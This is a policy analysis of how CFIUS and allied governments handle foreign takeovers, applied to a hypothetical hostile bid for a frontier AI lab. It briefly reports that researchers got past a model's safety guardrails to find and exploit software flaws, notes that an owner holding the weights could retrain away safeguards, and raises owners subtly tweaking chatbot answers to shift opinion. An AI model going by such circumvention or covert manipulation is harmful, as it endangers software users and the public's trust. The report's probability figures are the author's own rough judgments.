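The ruling helps buyers who have closed their deals more than it helps bidders. Wakeman (2014) emphasizes in *Bringing More Due Process to CFIUS* that Ralls won because it already owned the projects. A bidder whose offer is still pending owns little or nothing of the target, so it has a weaker claim to the same protection. CFIUS did explain its unclassified concerns to Broadcom before the 2018 order, but it could abandon that practice more easily than it could a constitutional duty.

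Ralls also claimed that it had been treated unequally. It said that dozens or even hundreds of foreign-made, foreign-owned turbines already stood in or near the same restricted airspace, and the government conceded that other foreign-owned turbines were nearby. The district court held that Section 721 barred this claim, and Ralls did not appeal that point. If other courts agree, a bidder will not be able to overturn an order by showing that an earlier president allowed a similar deal.

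### The first lawsuit to enforce an order

After Ralls, CFIUS began sending companies "due process letters", which set out its concerns and, as far as possible, the unclassified information behind them. No court reviewed this procedure until the Jupiter case, almost 12 years later.

CFIUS twice extended Suirui's deadline to sell Jupiter, the second time to February 3, 2026, according to the Justice Department (2026). Suirui missed that deadline too, and the department sued six days later. The suit was the government's first to enforce an order under Section 721.

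Suirui argued that the letters contained only summaries and that Ralls entitled it to the underlying unclassified record. The judge let Suirui raise this defense but rejected it on May 26. The judge did not have to decide whether Suirui was dangerous, because both sides accepted that courts cannot review the president's findings.

The court then transferred control of Jupiter from Suirui to a receiver, an outside manager who runs a company on a court's behalf.

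Freshfields' *Jupiter Out of Orbit* (2026) calls the decision a significant win for CFIUS. Aimen Mir, who heads the firm's CFIUS practice, wrote the Treasury's letters to Broadcom in 2018, so the firm has inside knowledge of the committee's methods. The court required evidence that leaving Suirui in charge would cause harm, rather than relying on the president's finding alone. But it accepted that Suirui's control of Jupiter was itself the danger, without proof that Suirui had misused that control.

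This was a preliminary ruling, and Suirui appealed, but it suggests that a buyer who ignores an order will probably lose control of the business long before the lawsuit ends. It does not show that the government can rescue the business. Suirui said it needed the Chinese government's approval to sell, which had complicated the process. In June the receiver expected Jupiter to run out of cash by mid-July, and in August The Wire China's *Jupiter's Descent* (2026) described a company close to bankruptcy with its ownership still in dispute.

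### Deals that never reach a president

The six cases were chosen because a government publicly stopped or reversed each takeover. They are not a random sample of foreign takeovers, most of which end differently.

Presidents had prohibited 11 deals by late August 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service. Nine of those orders came from reviews that began between 2016 and 2025. Companies filed 2,263 notices in that decade, according to CFIUS, so presidents prohibited about one deal for every 250 notices. The rate looks much higher for semiconductor companies, but it is based on a single order. CFIUS received 37 notices about makers of semiconductors and other electronic components from 2023 to 2025. Of the semiconductor deals in reviews from those years, a president prohibited only the Emcore deal.

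These figures understate the risk for two reasons. Companies often withdraw a notice and refile it, so one deal can count several times. Many buyers also give up when they learn that CFIUS will recommend a prohibition. Wakeman explains that abandoning the deal is usually better for a company than a public order that labels it a security threat.

The 2025 figures allow a rough correction. Companies withdrew 61 of their 207 notices but refiled most of them. They abandoned seven deals because of security concerns or CFIUS's proposed conditions, and the president prohibited two more. Kirkland & Ellis estimates that the 207 notices represented about 170 separate deals, so security concerns ended roughly one in 19. A count of presidential orders alone would include only two of these nine failed deals.

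The risk was clearly higher for Chinese buyers. They filed 33 notices in 2025, but Kirkland & Ellis infers that these covered no more than about 15 deals. Both prohibitions from that year's notices, Jupiter and Emcore, involved Chinese control. If CFIUS counted both buyers as Chinese, it prohibited at least two deals in 15. But both companies had closed their deals without filing, and filed only after CFIUS contacted them. A Chinese buyer that files before closing might have better odds, or might give up, as seven buyers did.

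A buyer that takes its deal to the president over CFIUS's objections has had almost no chance of immediate success. All nine presidential decisions from the 2016–2025 reviews were prohibitions. The committee normally sends the president only deals whose problems it could not resolve and that the parties would not abandon.

None of these numbers include buyers who consulted a lawyer and never made an offer. That group may be large in the most sensitive industries, where buyers expect the government to object.

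### Magnachip, 2021: no order needed

Magnachip Semiconductor's sale to a Chinese buyer failed without a presidential order. In March 2021 the company agreed to sell itself to Wise Road Capital, a Chinese private equity firm, for about $1.4 billion. Magnachip made display and power chips. It was a Delaware company listed in New York, but its research and manufacturing were in South Korea.

The companies had not planned to file with CFIUS, but the Treasury asked them to, and in June an interim order prevented them from closing the deal during the review. In August CFIUS told them it had found national security risks and knew of no conditions that would resolve them. They withdrew their notice, filed again and still could not win approval. In December they abandoned the deal, and Wise Road's side owed Magnachip a termination fee of about $70 million.

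Because no president acted, Magnachip is not among the 11 prohibitions. The government also never had to defend its claim to jurisdiction over a company with so little business in the United States. Outsiders could follow the case mainly because a listed company, unlike a private one, must tell its shareholders when a merger runs into trouble.

### US Steel, 2025: a prohibition that turned into a bargain

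In December 2023 Nippon Steel, Japan's largest steelmaker, agreed to buy U.S. Steel for about $14 billion. The members of CFIUS could not agree on a recommendation. President Biden prohibited the deal on January 3, 2025, saying the country needed a major American-owned steelmaker to keep its supply secure. The companies sued, and in April President Trump ordered a new review.

In June Trump allowed the purchase on condition that the companies sign a national security agreement. The agreement gave the government a "golden share", which carries veto rights but no claim to the profits. The government can use it, for example, to stop U.S. Steel from moving its headquarters out of Pittsburgh or shifting production abroad. Nippon Steel also promised to invest about $11 billion in the United States by 2028.

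The same buyer acquired the same company less than six months after a president had forbidden it. Kirkland & Ellis warn against treating the case as a template, because it involved an unusually public review, a lawsuit and a change of president. But it shows that the government may still negotiate after prohibiting a deal. The government also never enforced Trump's 2020 order that the Chinese company ByteDance give up Musical.ly, an app it had merged into TikTok.

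Nippon Steel could bargain partly because Biden's stated concern was about production. The government can see whether a steel mill is open and where a company has its headquarters, and a golden share lets it veto a closure or a move beforehand. A golden share in Lattice or HieFo would have been much less useful, because the government could not have used it to find out what engineers were explaining to their owner.

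Qualcomm falls in between. A golden share with a veto over research cuts might have addressed the Treasury's public concern about 5G, and Broadcom might well have accepted one to save a $117 billion deal. But it would not have addressed the concerns about foreign third parties in the classified part of the case.

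## Where an AI developer differs from a chipmaker

A company that loses access to a chip factory has to find or build another. Nexperia's Chinese business took most of a year to reach mass production with replacements for its European wafers. An AI model's weights, however, are a computer file, and a copy works as well as the original.

Lattice is the closest chip case to an AI developer because it owned no factories, and chip designs, like model weights, are files. But a copied chip design is useless until a factory makes the chip, whereas copied weights can run on computers that are already for sale or rent.

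### How long a copy takes

Leading labs rarely publish the size of their best models, so this example assumes a model with 1 trillion weights. If each weight takes up 16 bits, the file is 2 terabytes and fits on a portable drive. Compressing the weights to about 4 bits each reduces the file to half a terabyte, usually with some loss of quality. The copying time is the file's size in bits divided by the connection's speed in bits per second.

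| Connection speed | Full file (2 terabytes) | Compressed file (0.5 terabytes) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 megabits per second | 18.5 days | 4.6 days |
| 100 megabits per second | 1.9 days | 11 hours |
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 67 minutes |
| 10 gigabits per second | 27 minutes | 7 minutes |

CFIUS's first review lasts up to 45 days. In that time, a 1-gigabit-per-second connection, which many offices have, could send the full file 243 times. Dechert tells companies to expect the whole process, including preparing a full notice, to add three and a half to five months to a deal.

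A lab can defend itself against theft by limiting how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights, as the slowest connection in the table shows. A theft then takes weeks instead of hours, which gives security staff a better chance of noticing it. But the limit does little against a new owner, who could raise it or approve the transfer. Any alarm would go to the owner's own employees.

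Anyone with a copy also needs hardware to run it. An Nvidia H100, a widely used data center chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the full file would need at least 25 of them. In November 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls, tightened its rules on renting such chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a license to supply a data center they know will provide large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China. The threshold is roughly the computing power of 760 H100s. One copy of the example model would need only about 3 percent of that, so the rule would hardly stop a Chinese company from running it on rented chips outside China. Serving millions of customers would take far more hardware.

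A bidder with a copy of the model would permanently have its current capabilities, even though the bidder would not learn from it how the lab trained the model, and the copy would lose value as the lab released better ones.

Divestment works much less well for weights than for a factory, because the seller can keep a copy of the weights. When Nexperia sold Newport, it no longer had the factory. An audit like the one allowed in the HieFo order can cover the computers officials know about, but it cannot prove that nobody kept a copy on a drive in another country. A government protects the weights if it blocks a bid before the bidder gets access to them, since ordering a sale later may recover only the business.

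This makes early action more urgent. It probably also makes a block somewhat more likely, since a government with doubts about a buyer can't count on correcting its mistake later. Weights are easier to secure than engineers' know-how, though, because few employees need a complete copy and computers can record who opens the file. A buyer from an allied country could offer to leave the weights with American custodians approved by the government. CFIUS would still have to decide what to do about the training methods, which the lab's researchers know from memory.

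### Access before ownership

In a friendly deal, the buyer normally inspects the target before committing, a process called due diligence. It reads contracts and accounts and questions the managers. In an AI deal it may also ask how the models were trained and which experiments failed. A few pages of answers could save a competitor months of expensive work. The buyer does not need the weights for due diligence, because it can test a model through the same online service that customers use.

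Section 721 does little to limit due diligence, since showing documents to a possible buyer does not by itself give the buyer control of the company or an investment in it. The target has to protect itself, for example by letting only outside experts see the most sensitive material. Export controls can forbid some disclosures, but only of technology they cover.

A hostile bidder gets none of this, because the board has no reason to open its files. The bidder has to work from public information until it wins directors' seats or the board gives in, so a hostile bid for a lab is at first less dangerous than a friendly one. That changes once the bidder wins a board majority, because the new directors could give its engineers access to the weights or loosen the lab's security long before any merger closes. CFIUS postponed Qualcomm's vote partly to prevent this kind of early influence, and it would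 have a stronger reason to do so for a lab. A single minority director has much less power but still receives confidential reports about products, security and research plans.

An investor might try to get around the rules on board seats by buying shares first and taking the seat later. *CFIUS Issues Guidance On Disclosure of Information About Limited Partner Investors* (Fagan, Finstuen and colleagues, 2023) describes how CFIUS responded to such staged deals. In the committee's example, a foreign company buys 25 percent of a business on July 1 but agrees not to exercise control until CFIUS has finished its review. If the deal requires a mandatory filing, the buyer must file by June 1, which is 30 days before it receives its first share.

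Fagan and colleagues object that this contradicts the Treasury's own explanation of the rule in 2020, and that it could delay money a young company urgently needs. They have a point about the wording, but the stricter reading has a practical advantage for an AI lab, because an investor who already owns a quarter of the company may get informal access that isn't in any contract.

Because a buyer can get access early, it is more important for the government to step in before a board election or a first investment. Early access adds little reason to refuse a buyer the government would otherwise accept.

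### Are model weights a "critical technology"?

As of December 2026, no entry on the US export control list specifically covers model weights. There was one for almost two years, but the government never enforced it.

BIS created the entry in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, as part of the AI Diffusion Rule. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, the entry covered models whose developers had kept the weights private and had used more than 10<sup>26</sup> computational operations to train them. BIS would normally have refused a license to export such weights.

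Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply with most of the rule, according to GAO, the audit office of Congress. Two days before the deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule, and BIS stopped enforcing it. But the rule was still in the regulations in mid-2026, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls* (2026). BIS formally removed the entry for model weights on November 19, 2026.

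The list largely determines which technologies are "critical" under Section 721, and so when a foreign buyer must file with CFIUS before closing. Critical technologies include "emerging and foundational technologies". While the weights entry was on the list, a cautious lawyer would probably have advised a foreign investor in a leading lab to file, even though BIS was not enforcing the entry. The November rule removed that reason to file.

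The government also briefly restricted foreigners' use of two models in 2026. On June 12, the Commerce Department sent a letter to Anthropic, the San Francisco lab that develops Claude. The letter required a license before any foreign person anywhere, including the lab's foreign employees in the United States, could use Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Another American company had told officials that researchers had found a way around the safety guardrails, which could let users find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. Anthropic said the reported weaknesses were minor and also found in other models, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*.

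According to HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026), Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. It could not separate foreign users from Americans that quickly, so it switched both models off for everyone. On June 26 the government let a limited group use Mythos again, and on June 30 it lifted the controls. A 90-minute deadline is extremely short for a government order, but it is still long enough to send the compressed file in the example over a 1-gigabit-per-second connection.

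The Commerce Department relied partly on its power to put interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies. Section 721 refers to the same power, so the two models may have been critical technologies for those 18 days. Neither CFIUS nor the Commerce Department has said so, and the letter's legal basis was uncertain. Mayer Brown points out that BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet is not an export if the user receives no code or technology. A legal technology company with staff in Canada sued to overturn the letter.

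If the letter did have this effect, the government could turn a lab into a critical technology business immediately, and a foreign bidder might find out only later. Sending someone the weights would also be much easier to describe as an export than letting them type questions into a website.

A lab can also come under the stricter rules because of the personal data it holds. The rules cover businesses that hold certain sensitive personal data on more than 1 million people, and users of AI chat services often discuss their health and finances. The rules on small stakes would then apply even if the lab had no critical technology. A filing would be mandatory if the buyer acquired at least 25 percent of the lab's votes and a foreign government held at least 49 percent of the buyer.

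The president can block a full takeover in any case, so removing the weights entry doesn't change how likely a block is. The government does lose some early warning, mainly about quiet purchases of small stakes, since it would hear about a public bid for a famous lab from the news.

### AI in British and European law

AI is one of the sectors with mandatory notification under the UK's NSI Act, but the 2021 regulations cover only AI used to identify or track people, objects or events, AI for advanced robotics, and AI for cyber security. They do not mention general-purpose models. A lab whose models find software flaws would probably be covered through its cyber security work, but the developer of a writing assistant might not be.

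The government opened a consultation in July 2025 on updating the sector definitions. A new definition of AI would change who has to notify, but not which deals ministers can stop.

The Act also applies to companies based abroad if they do business in the UK. A foreign buyer of an American lab with a research office in London might need British approval too. Britain would then have the kind of leverage the United States had over Aixtron, unless the lab could close the London office and move its staff.

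The European Union leaves the decision on each foreign investment to its member states. The European Commission can give its opinion on a deal but cannot block it. The EU's 2019 screening regulation names AI as a technology member states may consider, but does not require them to screen anything. In December 2025, negotiators for the member states and the European Parliament agreed on a revision that would require every member state to screen foreign investment in the same sensitive areas, including AI. Member states would have a transition period, so the requirement could not apply before 2027.

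More governments can therefore review a bid for a lab than could review most of the chip deals, so at least one is more likely to object. Only the government with authority over the lab's model weights and main research team could be sure of stopping the whole deal.

### Foreign money already in the labs

Foreign investors already own parts of the leading American labs. The Japanese technology investor SoftBank held about 11 percent of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, at the end of 2025. MGX, an investment company backed by the government of Abu Dhabi, has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI. Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, GIC, was one of two lead investors when Anthropic raised $30 billion in February 2026. The Qatar Investment Authority has also invested in Anthropic and xAI.

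Investors in private companies seldom publish the rights attached to their shares, so outsiders cannot tell whether any of these funds receives technical information. More is known about Anthropic's largest corporate investors, because the company applied in October 2026 to sell shares to the public. Its application to US securities regulators, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), describes Class N shares, which generally have no votes. Most holders of these shares are Anthropic's business partners. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026), the American companies Amazon and Google would together own about 28 percent of the stock after the offering, without ordinary voting control.

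Anthropic's Class N shares generally convert into voting shares when the holder sells them to an unrelated buyer. A foreign bidder that bought Amazon's stake would therefore get votes that Amazon never had, although Anthropic's other takeover defenses would limit how the bidder could use them. CFIUS would need to consider the rights the buyer would receive, including those votes.

Some foreign money also reaches the labs through investment funds. CFIUS used to accept summary information about small, passive investors in well-known funds from allied countries, according to Fagan and colleagues. Since 2023 it has told funds that it may ask for the identity of every foreign investor, however small, even if the fund has promised to keep the name secret. Once a review is under way, the fund has three days to answer. This makes it harder to invest foreign state money through a fund with American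 managers, as Canyon Bridge did.

These stakes are a poor guide to a takeover, because a lab with dozens of investors can refuse any one of them far more easily than Canyon Bridge could refuse its main backer. The US government appears to tolerate large passive investments from Japan, Singapore and the Gulf states, so it seems less likely to object to foreign money in itself. But it has not had to decide publicly whether one of those investors could take control of a lab.

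A friendly investor that has behaved well for years might benefit from already holding a stake. The Treasury has proposed a Known Investor Program that could simplify filings for foreign investors who often come before CFIUS, according to the Congressional Research Service. Dechert warns companies not to assume that joining would guarantee approval or exempt a deal from review.

### How much the government depends on the labs

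The Pentagon had classified contracts with Qualcomm for which it had no other supplier. It has spread its AI work more widely, awarding contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in the summer of 2025. If a foreign buyer took over one of these labs, the Pentagon could give more work to the other three, although switching would take time and the models differ.

The US government has already tried to do without one AI developer, Anthropic. The company refused to loosen contract terms that barred the use of its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. In February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using those models, and the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* says the Pentagon had never before applied that label to an American company. Anthropic challenged the decision in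 court.

A foreign bidder might argue that the government can't call Anthropic's products a risk and also claim a need to keep the company American. That would be a reasonable answer to an argument about military supply, but not to the concern that a foreign owner could use the models against the United States.

This concern has grown as the models have become more capable. In April 2026 Anthropic judged its newest model too dangerous for public release. It gave access only to the US government and a few dozen companies, according to HSF Kramer, and the model reportedly found flaws in widely used software that human researchers had missed for decades. The government was therefore relying on an Anthropic model for security testing within weeks of ordering agencies to stop using the company's products. An executive order of June 2 invited labs to let officials examine their most capable models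 for up to 30 days before release. If CFIUS reviewed a bid, it could use the government's own tests of the models the buyer would get.

Chris Pilkerton, the Treasury official who runs CFIUS's work, said in June that AI was "top of mind" and that the question was "the potential weaponization" of the technology (MLex, 2026). Mark Skerry, a lawyer who advises companies on CFIUS reviews, told MLex that the committee looked hardest at AI agents, especially in defense and aerospace, but was also interested in companies that only supply the developers of military technology. A lab whose models run inside another company's defense product could fall into that group even without a Pentagon contract.

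Dependence on a single supplier was thus a stronger reason to protect Qualcomm than it would be for most labs. But foreign control of the technology is more dangerous with a lab than with a chipmaker, which on balance makes a block more likely. The best evidence is the June export order, in which the government stopped foreigners from using two models even through a service that Anthropic controlled and could switch off. An owner with the weights could run the models without Anthropic's outside filters and retrain them to remove the remaining safeguards.

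But the order lasted only 18 days, and the government lifted it after working with Anthropic on a specific problem. The government had allowed foreign customers to use Fable before the order and allowed them to again afterwards. Officials evidently accept foreign use of a powerful American model when the developer can restrict or cut off access. A foreign takeover would let the buyer decide whether to do so.

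## A hostile foreign bid for a frontier AI lab, step by step

A hostile bid depends on shareholders being able to replace the board. Ordinary shareholders cannot do that at Anthropic, OpenAI or SpaceX, the rocket company that has merged with Elon Musk's lab xAI, so a hostile bid for any of the three would almost certainly fail before a government had to rule on it. A lab with an ordinary share structure would be much more vulnerable to a hostile bid, and the Qualcomm case suggests how the US government would respond.

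### Which labs have sold shares to the public

Anthropic completed its initial public offering on November 20 (Anthropic, 2026). The offering covered 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, valuing the company at $1.5 trillion, according to AP's *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). Anyone who bought all of those shares would own only about 6 percent of Anthropic.

xAI became part of a listed company in June 2026, when SpaceX raised $75 billion, according to Ruwitch's *SpaceX blasts off with a record-breaking $75 billion IPO* (2026). Google and Meta, which also develop frontier models, have been listed for many years, and their founders hold shares with extra votes.

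OpenAI is still private. It gave US securities regulators a confidential draft filing in June, according to Wehner's *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (2026). Its president, Greg Brockman, said in November that the company expected to be ready to list in 2027 (Kitson, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*, 2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reports that the company was meanwhile seeking up to $20 billion from private investors at a target valuation of $1.25 trillion.

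These prices alone would discourage most bidders. A bid for Anthropic at its offering price would be almost 13 times Broadcom's $117 billion offer for Qualcomm. Even before the offering, Anthropic had $131 billion on hand, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

### Anthropic's two special shares

Two shares with no right to profits determine who runs Anthropic. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body with five seats, holds the only Class T share and uses it to elect and remove a majority of the directors. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds the only Class F share. According to Anthropic's registration statement, that share carries 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters, including the election of the remaining directors.

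The public bought Class A shares, which have one vote each but together can never carry more than 49.9 percent of the votes, as Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. A bidder could buy every Class A share and still fail to elect any directors.

Offering a very high price would not help much either. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the arrangements are meant to insulate the trustees from any financial interest in the company, so they should gain nothing from a sale. The co-founders each own about 240 million Class A shares, worth almost $20 billion at the offering price, but they have pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity.

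The founders' share can fail as a defense in two ways. If the founders cannot reach a majority on how to vote it, its votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. A bidder with 60 percent of the Class A votes would then get 60 percent of the founders' votes and win the board seats that the trust does not fill. The share also disappears once the company that holds it has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days.

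In both situations the trust would still choose most of the board. Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. The trust might therefore be unable to stop a sale that they all wanted, although such a sale would hardly be hostile.

### OpenAI's foundation and Musk's offer

A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls the for-profit company that owns OpenAI's business. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed when it reorganized, sets out the foundation's powers. The foundation alone appoints the company's directors. The company needs the foundation's written approval to sell itself or its material assets, or to create most kinds of new shares that carry votes for directors. These powers come with the foundation's Class N shares, which differ from Anthropic's nonvoting shares of the same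 name.

When the reorganization closed in October 2025, the foundation held 26 percent of the stock and Microsoft held about 27 percent, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Employees and other investors held the rest. A bidder that bought out everyone except the foundation would have owned 74 percent of OpenAI but could not have appointed any directors. Not For Private Gain, a campaign that has pressed OpenAI to keep its charitable purpose, notes that the foundation's right to dismiss directors is not exclusive. Other shareholders may therefore be able to remove directors, but the foundation would choose their replacements.

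The foundation must also give California's attorney general at least 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control. This gives the state, which supervises charitable assets, time to examine the terms and go to court, but the memorandum does not include a veto.

On February 10, 2025, an investor group led by Elon Musk offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI. Sam Altman, the chief executive, turned it down the same day (Clark and Metz, *Altman says ‘no thank you’ to reported Musk bid for OpenAI*, 2025). The board unanimously rejected it four days later, and its chair, Bret Taylor, said OpenAI was "not for sale" (Ghaffary and Metz, *‘OpenAI is not for sale’*, 2025). OpenAI's lawyer wrote to Musk's lawyer that the proposal was not in the best interests of OpenAI's mission (Arab News, *OpenAI board unanimously rejects Elon Musk’s $97.4 billion proposal*, 2025).

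Musk could not take the offer to shareholders, because a nonprofit has none. The board also had little reason to regret rejecting it, since the foundation's stake was worth about $130 billion by October. CFIUS reviews only foreign investment, so OpenAI could not have relied on it to stop an all-American group.

SpaceX has a simpler defense, because nobody can take it over unless Musk agrees. His Class B shares have ten votes each and elect a majority of the board, according to the registration statement that SpaceX (2026) filed in May. In *AI*, a newsletter post about a possible merger with Tesla, Parekh (2026) puts Musk's share of the votes at 84 percent.

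### An invented bid for a less protected lab

Not every lab will have such defenses. Of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025, 16 had only one class of stock, according to figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter that Lichtenberg cites. A smaller lab might also list with a single class, or give up its protections when it badly needs money.

Suppose an American lab has one vote per share and nine directors, all of whom stand for election every year. It is worth $150 billion and spends $12 billion a year on research and computing. A listed electronics company from an allied country offers $200 billion for it. The bidder has no controlling shareholder, but it runs data centers in Asia with two Chinese partners. It plans to borrow $100 billion, which would cost $6 billion a year at 6 percent interest.

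This scenario closely resembles Broadcom's bid for Qualcomm, the only hostile bid among the cases. The deadlines below come from current US rules, but the actions of the bidder, the lab and the officials are inferred.

#### Days 1 to 20: the offer and the candidates

The bidder announces its offer on day 1, and the lab's board rejects it within a week. The board probably also adopts a poison pill, which lets every other shareholder buy new shares cheaply once one buyer's stake passes a set limit. The pill makes buying control on the stock market extremely expensive, but shareholders can still vote for different directors, so on day 14 the bidder nominates candidates for five of the nine board seats. The election is due on day 70.

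#### Days 21 to 30: the lab reports its bidder

On day 21 the lab files a notice with CFIUS on its own. Qualcomm did so 84 days after Broadcom's first offer. In 2018 Svor, Weimer and Whitten, in *Why CFIUS Intervened In Broadcom’s Bid For Qualcomm*, called such a filing highly unusual and wondered whether other targets would copy it. A lab's lawyers would now consider it an obvious option. They could not file immediately, because a full notice takes two to four weeks to prepare, according to Dechert.

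The lab's directors would be wise to announce the filing, or at least warn shareholders about it in general terms. Qualcomm's public warnings helped it defeat the shareholders who later sued.

The government might not wait for the lab to file a notice. Officials would learn about a $200 billion bid from the news and could file one themselves. If they feared that technology would leak in the meantime, the Commerce Department could act even faster. Its letter to Anthropic in June 2026 gave the company 90 minutes to comply.

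#### Days 30 to 75: the first review and the interim order

Suppose CFIUS accepts the lab's notice on day 30. Its first review can then last until day 75, five days after the election. If the bidder's candidates win, they could open the lab's files to the bidder while CFIUS is still reviewing the case.

CFIUS would therefore very likely postpone the election. It did so at Qualcomm two days before the vote, when its legal power was uncertain. Congress has since written the power to suspend a deal into law, so CFIUS could act earlier, perhaps around day 60. It could forbid the lab to count votes or sign a merger agreement, as it did with Qualcomm. It might also ban the lab from giving the bidder any weights or training methods, but the postponement would already largely prevent this by keeping in place the existing board, which doesn't want to share them.

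The bidder could argue that it has only proposed board candidates and controls nothing. CFIUS would answer that its rules treat collecting proxies as a transaction. Svor and colleagues thought Qualcomm's filing was unusual, but found it even more unusual that CFIUS intervened in a board election because the winners might later approve a merger. Now that CFIUS has done this once, a second intervention would surprise fewer people.

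Whatever CFIUS eventually decides, a delay also gives the lab's board weeks to find a white knight, a friendlier buyer that shareholders might prefer. An American white knight would not need CFIUS approval.

#### Days 75 to 120: the investigation and the talks

CFIUS would probably not finish in its first 45 days, because the bid raises several concerns. The Chinese partners would get the closest attention. Svor and colleagues cite reports that Broadcom earned more than half of its revenue from China, and they warn that CFIUS may examine a buyer's important business relationships even if the buyer is not Chinese. Officials would want to know what the partners can demand from the bidder. A contract that gives them early access to the bidder's new products would worry officials much more than an ordinary building lease.

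The debt would support the same argument the Treasury made about Qualcomm. Interest payments would equal half of the lab's spending on research and computing. Since a lab's lead over its competitors may last only months, cuts to that spending would hurt it sooner than they would have hurt Qualcomm.

CFIUS might also worry that a foreign owner could sway public opinion, a concern that did not arise with chips. Mark Skerry, the lawyer who spoke to MLex, expected officials to examine how AI determines what people see on social media, since "even a slight tweak" could change the views of many Americans. The owner of a popular chatbot could similarly tweak its answers, and outsiders might struggle to notice.

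The bidder would then offer conditions. It could end its Chinese partnerships, borrow less, promise a minimum research budget and put government-approved Americans in charge of the model weights. The first two promises would remove much of the case against it. CFIUS could check research spending in the company's accounts, although a company can spend a lot on research and still do it badly. The training methods are the hardest to protect, because the bidder wants the lab largely for what its researchers know.

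Unlike Lattice's buyer, a hostile bidder would also be offering CFIUS conditions for a company whose managers want the talks to fail. CFIUS may accept only terms that it considers effective and verifiable, and it would naturally ask the lab whether they would work. The lab's security staff could give it many reasons why they would not. The talks would therefore probably fail, even on terms that might have been enough in a friendly deal.

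#### Days 120 to 135: withdrawal or an order

The investigation would end by day 120, or by day 135 if CFIUS used its 15-day extension. By then CFIUS would probably have told the bidder that it planned to recommend a prohibition. Most bidders would then withdraw.

If the bidder refused to withdraw, the president would have 15 days to decide. He would very likely block the deal, because all nine presidential decisions from recent reviews were prohibitions. The process could also end much sooner, as it did when Trump blocked Broadcom's bid eight days after the Treasury filed its own notice.

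The order would probably follow the White House's 2018 order, which banned Broadcom's takeover and disqualified its candidates. Two other provisions of that order would also be useful again. One required Broadcom to honor its commitments, as far as the order allowed, to shareholders who had already given it their proxies, so that they did not lose their votes on other matters. In the other, Trump reserved the power to issue further orders against both companies.

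The lab's board would survive the bid, but its shareholders would have lost an offer a third above the market price. Some might vote against the directors or support American candidates who promised to look for another buyer, and the prohibition would not prevent this.

Altogether, this bidder would have about a 90 percent chance of failing to get control. Confidence in that figure is only moderate, because it relies heavily on one case whose most important evidence is still classified.

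### Changing one fact at a time

The percentages in the table are rough judgments, since six cases are far too few to calculate them from. They cover both formal prohibitions and bids that the buyer withdraws under government pressure.

| What changes | Likely result | Chance that the government stops it | Confidence | Closest case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | CFIUS delays the vote and the bid fails | 90% | Moderate | Qualcomm |
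| The bidder is a Chinese state-backed fund | The bid fails quickly | 98% | High | Lattice |
| The bidder is a Gulf sovereign fund | It gets a passive stake but not control | 80% | Low | None close |
| The bidder is a US-managed fund with one dominant Chinese state investor | The bid fails | 95% | High | Lattice |
| The bidder is a US-managed fund with many small foreign investors | CFIUS has no jurisdiction | 10% | Moderate | None close |
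| The bidder moves to the United States before it bids | CFIUS probably has no jurisdiction | 25% | Low | Broadcom's later purchases |
| The lab is British | Britain blocks the bid or imposes strict conditions | 60% | Low | Newport Wafer Fab |

#### A Chinese state-backed fund

Obama blocked a Chinese-financed purchase of Aixtron, and Trump blocked one of Lattice, even though both companies wanted to be sold. A hostile bid for a lab would involve more sensitive technology and a target that opposed the sale. Dechert warns that some Chinese-linked investments in strategic sectors may be commercially impracticable, so most likely nobody would make such a bid. Banks would hesitate to finance it, and shareholders would have little reason to support an offer they did not expect to close.

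#### A Gulf sovereign fund

Gulf funds already own shares in several American labs, and no president has prohibited a purchase by an Emirati buyer. That record mostly shows that the government tolerates passive stakes. If such a fund took control of a lab, a foreign government would control the lab's model weights, and CFIUS would also ask about the fund's dealings with China.

A 2006 case suggests that opposition in Congress could undo a deal even if CFIUS approved it. CFIUS had cleared a deal that let DP World, a company owned by the government of Dubai, operate terminals at several American ports. Members of Congress from both parties objected so strongly that DP World agreed to sell the American business.

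A Gulf fund would probably not make a hostile bid. Its existing investments depend on good relations with the labs and with Washington, which such a bid would endanger. It could more easily negotiate for a larger stake without board seats or access to technical information. These are inferences from the funds' interests, since no Gulf fund has tried to take over a frontier lab.

#### A US-managed fund with foreign money

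The result here depends on how much of the money comes from one investor. The firm that tried to buy Lattice had American managers, but one Chinese-owned partner supplied 99 percent of the fund that the firm used for its next purchase. A bid for a lab from a fund like that would probably fail just as quickly.

If Americans managed a fund and supplied half its money, and 50 foreign investors supplied 1 percent each, the fund would probably not be a foreign person, because no foreign investor could put much pressure on the managers. CFIUS might still ask who the investors were, to check whether several of them answered to the same government.

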